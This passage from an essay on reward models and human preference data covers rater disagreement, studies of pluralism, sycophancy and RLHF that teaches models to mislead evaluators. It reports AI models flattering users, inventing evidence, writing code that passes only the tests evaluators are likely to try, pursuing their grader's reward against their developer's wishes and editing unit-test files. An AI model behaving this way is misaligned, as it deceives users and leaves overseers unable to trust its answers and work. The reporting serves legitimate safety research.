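A simpler explanation is that raters disagree about matters of taste, so there is little left to predict. Disagreement can even make the loss rise. If 60% of people prefer answer A, the average loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model scores A 0.41 higher than the other answer. If the model grows more confident and widens that gap to 2, the average loss rises to 0.93, even though the model still picks the more popular answer. In the style test, however, α rescales the gaps, which should remove most of this overconfidence, and the trend still stayed flat.

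Two other results suggest that disagreement isn't the main cause. NVIDIA had already dropped the HelpSteer2 pairs on which its annotators disagreed most, yet the loss on that set didn't fall either. Arena votes are more predictable than WorldPM's results suggest. The experimental Skywork model matched 79.8% of them, while the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM models matched 67% to 69% even after further training on chosen pairs. The two scoring methods differ slightly, but that probably doesn't explain a ten-point gap.

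The most likely explanation is that StackExchange voters and chatbot users apply standards that differ in more than style, and that the models soon learned whatever standards the two groups share. Forum votes still helped, since models trained first on them and then on the chosen pairs were 0.8 to 1.9 points more accurate on Arena votes than models trained on the chosen pairs alone.

### How a split vote becomes one answer

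When people disagree, a single reward model trained on everyone's labels learns the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, and nothing in the prompt shows which kind of user is asking. With enough labels, the short answer's score will be 0.41 higher. Best-of-N then picks the short answer whenever both are available, so the minority never gets the detailed answer it prefers.

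Reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty can soften this, depending on the strength of the penalty, β. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β). If the starting policy writes both answers equally often, the odds of a short answer become

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the policy writes the short answer 60% of the time, the same as its share of the vote. With β = 0.1 they are about 58 to 1, and the policy writes it 98% of the time. More labels only make the estimate of 60% more precise.

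### Who gives the ratings

The answer most people prefer can depend on who is asked. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants first described how they wanted an AI model to behave, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers with a slider. In some conversations, the researchers asked them to raise something that mattered to them or something people in their community disagree about.

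Most participants agreed that answers should be factual and helpful. They disagreed about how important it is for a model to reflect their own values, with ratings that ranged from unimportant to essential and averaged 54 out of 100.

The models' ranking changed with the group and the topic. Among participants in Africa, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher than overall, and in Asia a Llama model of the same size ranked seven places lower. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics but less well when people could ask about anything, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of this variation is chance, since even random groups of 100 participants produced quite different rankings.

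Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the whole population liked less. When 100 white participants chose, non-white participants were worse off than when a representative 100 did, even though average satisfaction was at least as high. In the US sample, the most popular model's answer was the participant's first choice out of four only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

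### What the raters can choose from

Raters with varied preferences can't express them if all the answers are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, people chose among four answers, including three that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as a religious and a secular outlook. Preferences varied widely within every country, but answers from 21 language models did not. In English, nearly all of them leaned toward secular values and individual self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

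A grieving person might want an answer that draws on their faith, but they can't choose one if every answer offered is secular. When a model wrote four answers independently, the usual method, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", this rose to 60%.

To test whether models could learn particular values from each kind of data, they then had GPT-4o label answers to the PRISM prompts according to one set of values at a time. After fine-tuning on the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the chosen values better than their starting versions only about half the time. After fine-tuning on varied answers written by a single model, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both labeled the data and judged the results,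 the experiment shows what models can learn from the data, but not whether people would prefer the trained models. More labels on the original answers would probably have helped little, because those answers provided few of the comparisons needed to learn the chosen values.

The team used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a question. Developers still have to decide what an assistant should do about the split. They could train a separate model for each group, let users choose, or look for answers that most groups accept.

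### Two years later

Personalized models may add less than these disagreements suggest. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years to compare four models without knowing which was which. The models were an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt, a model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a model trained on the same ratings in a way that let it adapt to each person.

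Participants preferred both trained models to the other two, and adapting the model to the individual added little. This is some of the best evidence that approval data works, because it comes from the people who gave the ratings, talking about subjects they chose. But the personalized model may have had too little to learn from, because the median PRISM participant had supplied only 19 comparisons and the answers they rated expressed similar values.

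GPT-4o also played the part of each participant. It reproduced the overall ranking of the models, but it predicted individual choices much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. AI labels may therefore substitute reasonably well for average opinion but poorly for a particular person's.

Training on the ratings also made both models wordier, more sycophantic, and more inclined to seek a personal relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in conversations that could be as short as two minutes, and Kirk and colleagues worry that the traits could be harmful over a longer period.

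### Approval for agreeing with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants praised a text more when the user said they liked it, and sometimes abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. To see whether preference data encourages this, they had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then predicted people's choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of being chosen, but no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

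The team then used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model from Claude 2's training. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison favored the agreeing answers, because the corrections gave no explanation and the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

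More human labels would fix this only if people reliably preferred the truth. Crowdworkers without internet access usually chose the response that corrected a misconception and explained the correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Optimizing for the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection made one model less likely to repeat users' mistakes, while reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more likely to do so. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference data can't be its only source.

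A larger study gives less reason to blame human labels. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often right. They had a language model grade how far answers agreed with users' claims and whether each claim was valid. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable one was, in percentage points.

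| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless sets | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People's preference for agreement was modest overall, and much of it came from cases where agreement was appropriate. Chatbot Arena is the exception that should worry developers, because its users favored agreement most on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as someone at fault in a quarrel insisting that they did nothing wrong. The gap in favor of agreement on Arena was also wider for high-stakes claims (16.3 points) than for low-stakes ones (7.8 points).

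Bhattacharjee and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Community Alignment, think the dataset's varied annotators and focus on values explain its smaller gap. Another reason is that in 70% of its comparisons, both answers agreed with the user equally. But even without those ties, people chose the more agreeable answer only 52% of the time, compared with 59% in each of the other two datasets. So how a team collects labels seems to matter, and adding Arena votes to a dataset could make a reward model trained on it less likely to favor answers that tell people they are wrong.

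A small average preference can still matter because reward models could exaggerate it, as they did with jargon. This study didn't train a reward model on the human labels to test this.

### Wrong answers that look right

A policy can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with reinforcement learning and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to test it.

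| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' errors before | Evaluators' errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. In the second row, people accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training, up from 41% and worse than if they had flipped a coin. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence from the passage, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the tests an evaluator was likely to try.

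No one had designed the rewards to encourage this. The reward model in the second row was trained on judgments from evaluators who had no time limit, so giving labelers more time may not be enough. The final evaluators did have a time limit, though, and might have caught more mistakes without one. The models were also small and are now old. A more capable model could get more answers right, but it could also make its wrong answers more convincing.

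Developers can't yet count on catching such answers by looking inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on errors that arose from ordinary training.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

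The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The case therefore doesn't prove that user ratings alone caused the problem. A thumbs-up is also a cruder signal than a comparison between two answers.

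Before release, the update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results. User approval had been part of both training and testing, so the user tests could not reveal the problem with training on approval.

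OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such behavior, even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but people give it after they have seen the results of the advice.

### What developers can add to approval data

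One remedy is to ask experts, who can recognize a false claim about medicine or a bug in a program. In OpenAI's case, they noticed what ordinary users did not. But expertise helps less with questions of taste, such as whether a grieving person should want a religious answer.

Written principles can specify what a reward model should reward when labelers are inconsistent, as in Constitutional AI. Sharma and colleagues found a simple version that needs no new labels. They put a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The Claude 2 reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic answers, though it still chose answers that agreed with the user more often than an ideal judge would have.

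Principles can also increase inappropriate agreement, the problem they are meant to solve. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make an AI judge reward agreement, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They turned these into rubrics (written lists of grading criteria) and used them to train a 3-billion-parameter model. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with rubrics that played down the same values. Among values chosen at random, some raised it and others lowered it. A team that replaces human approval with a rubric therefore still has to test what the rubric rewards.

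Developers can also use separate data to train against a known fault, though this corrects only the faults they have thought to look for. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found that models would agree with an obviously wrong sum if the user did, even when they could otherwise answer correctly. To counter this, they made synthetic examples from public language tasks that taught models not to change their answers to match a user's opinion. Meta similarly trained a separate reward model for safety in Llama 2, so that a single score didn't have to trade off safety against helpfulness.

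Sycophancy can also return after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Better preference data might help models resist this, but a developer would have to test them with such profiles to find out.

For some tasks, developers can avoid using approval and instead reward answers that a program or an answer key confirms, as ByteDance did. But the check has to cover what people care about. The programming reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment also came from a factual check, yet the model learned to pass the two simplest tests without getting better at the whole task. No program or answer key can check a letter of condolence, so developers still need preference data for the tasks where it is hardest to verify that approval is deserved.

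A model may also learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards, even against its developer's wishes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. A late version of o3 broke a promise to a supervisor 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% after training on the second. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The documents described an automated grader for code, and the evidence comes from one training run, so it doesn't show that learning from human preferences makes models seek reward.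 It does suggest that accurate labels may not be enough, because a model that only seeks reward can behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior. Factual checks such as unit tests don't remove this risk either. Redwood Research had trained two other models in the study to pass unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files.
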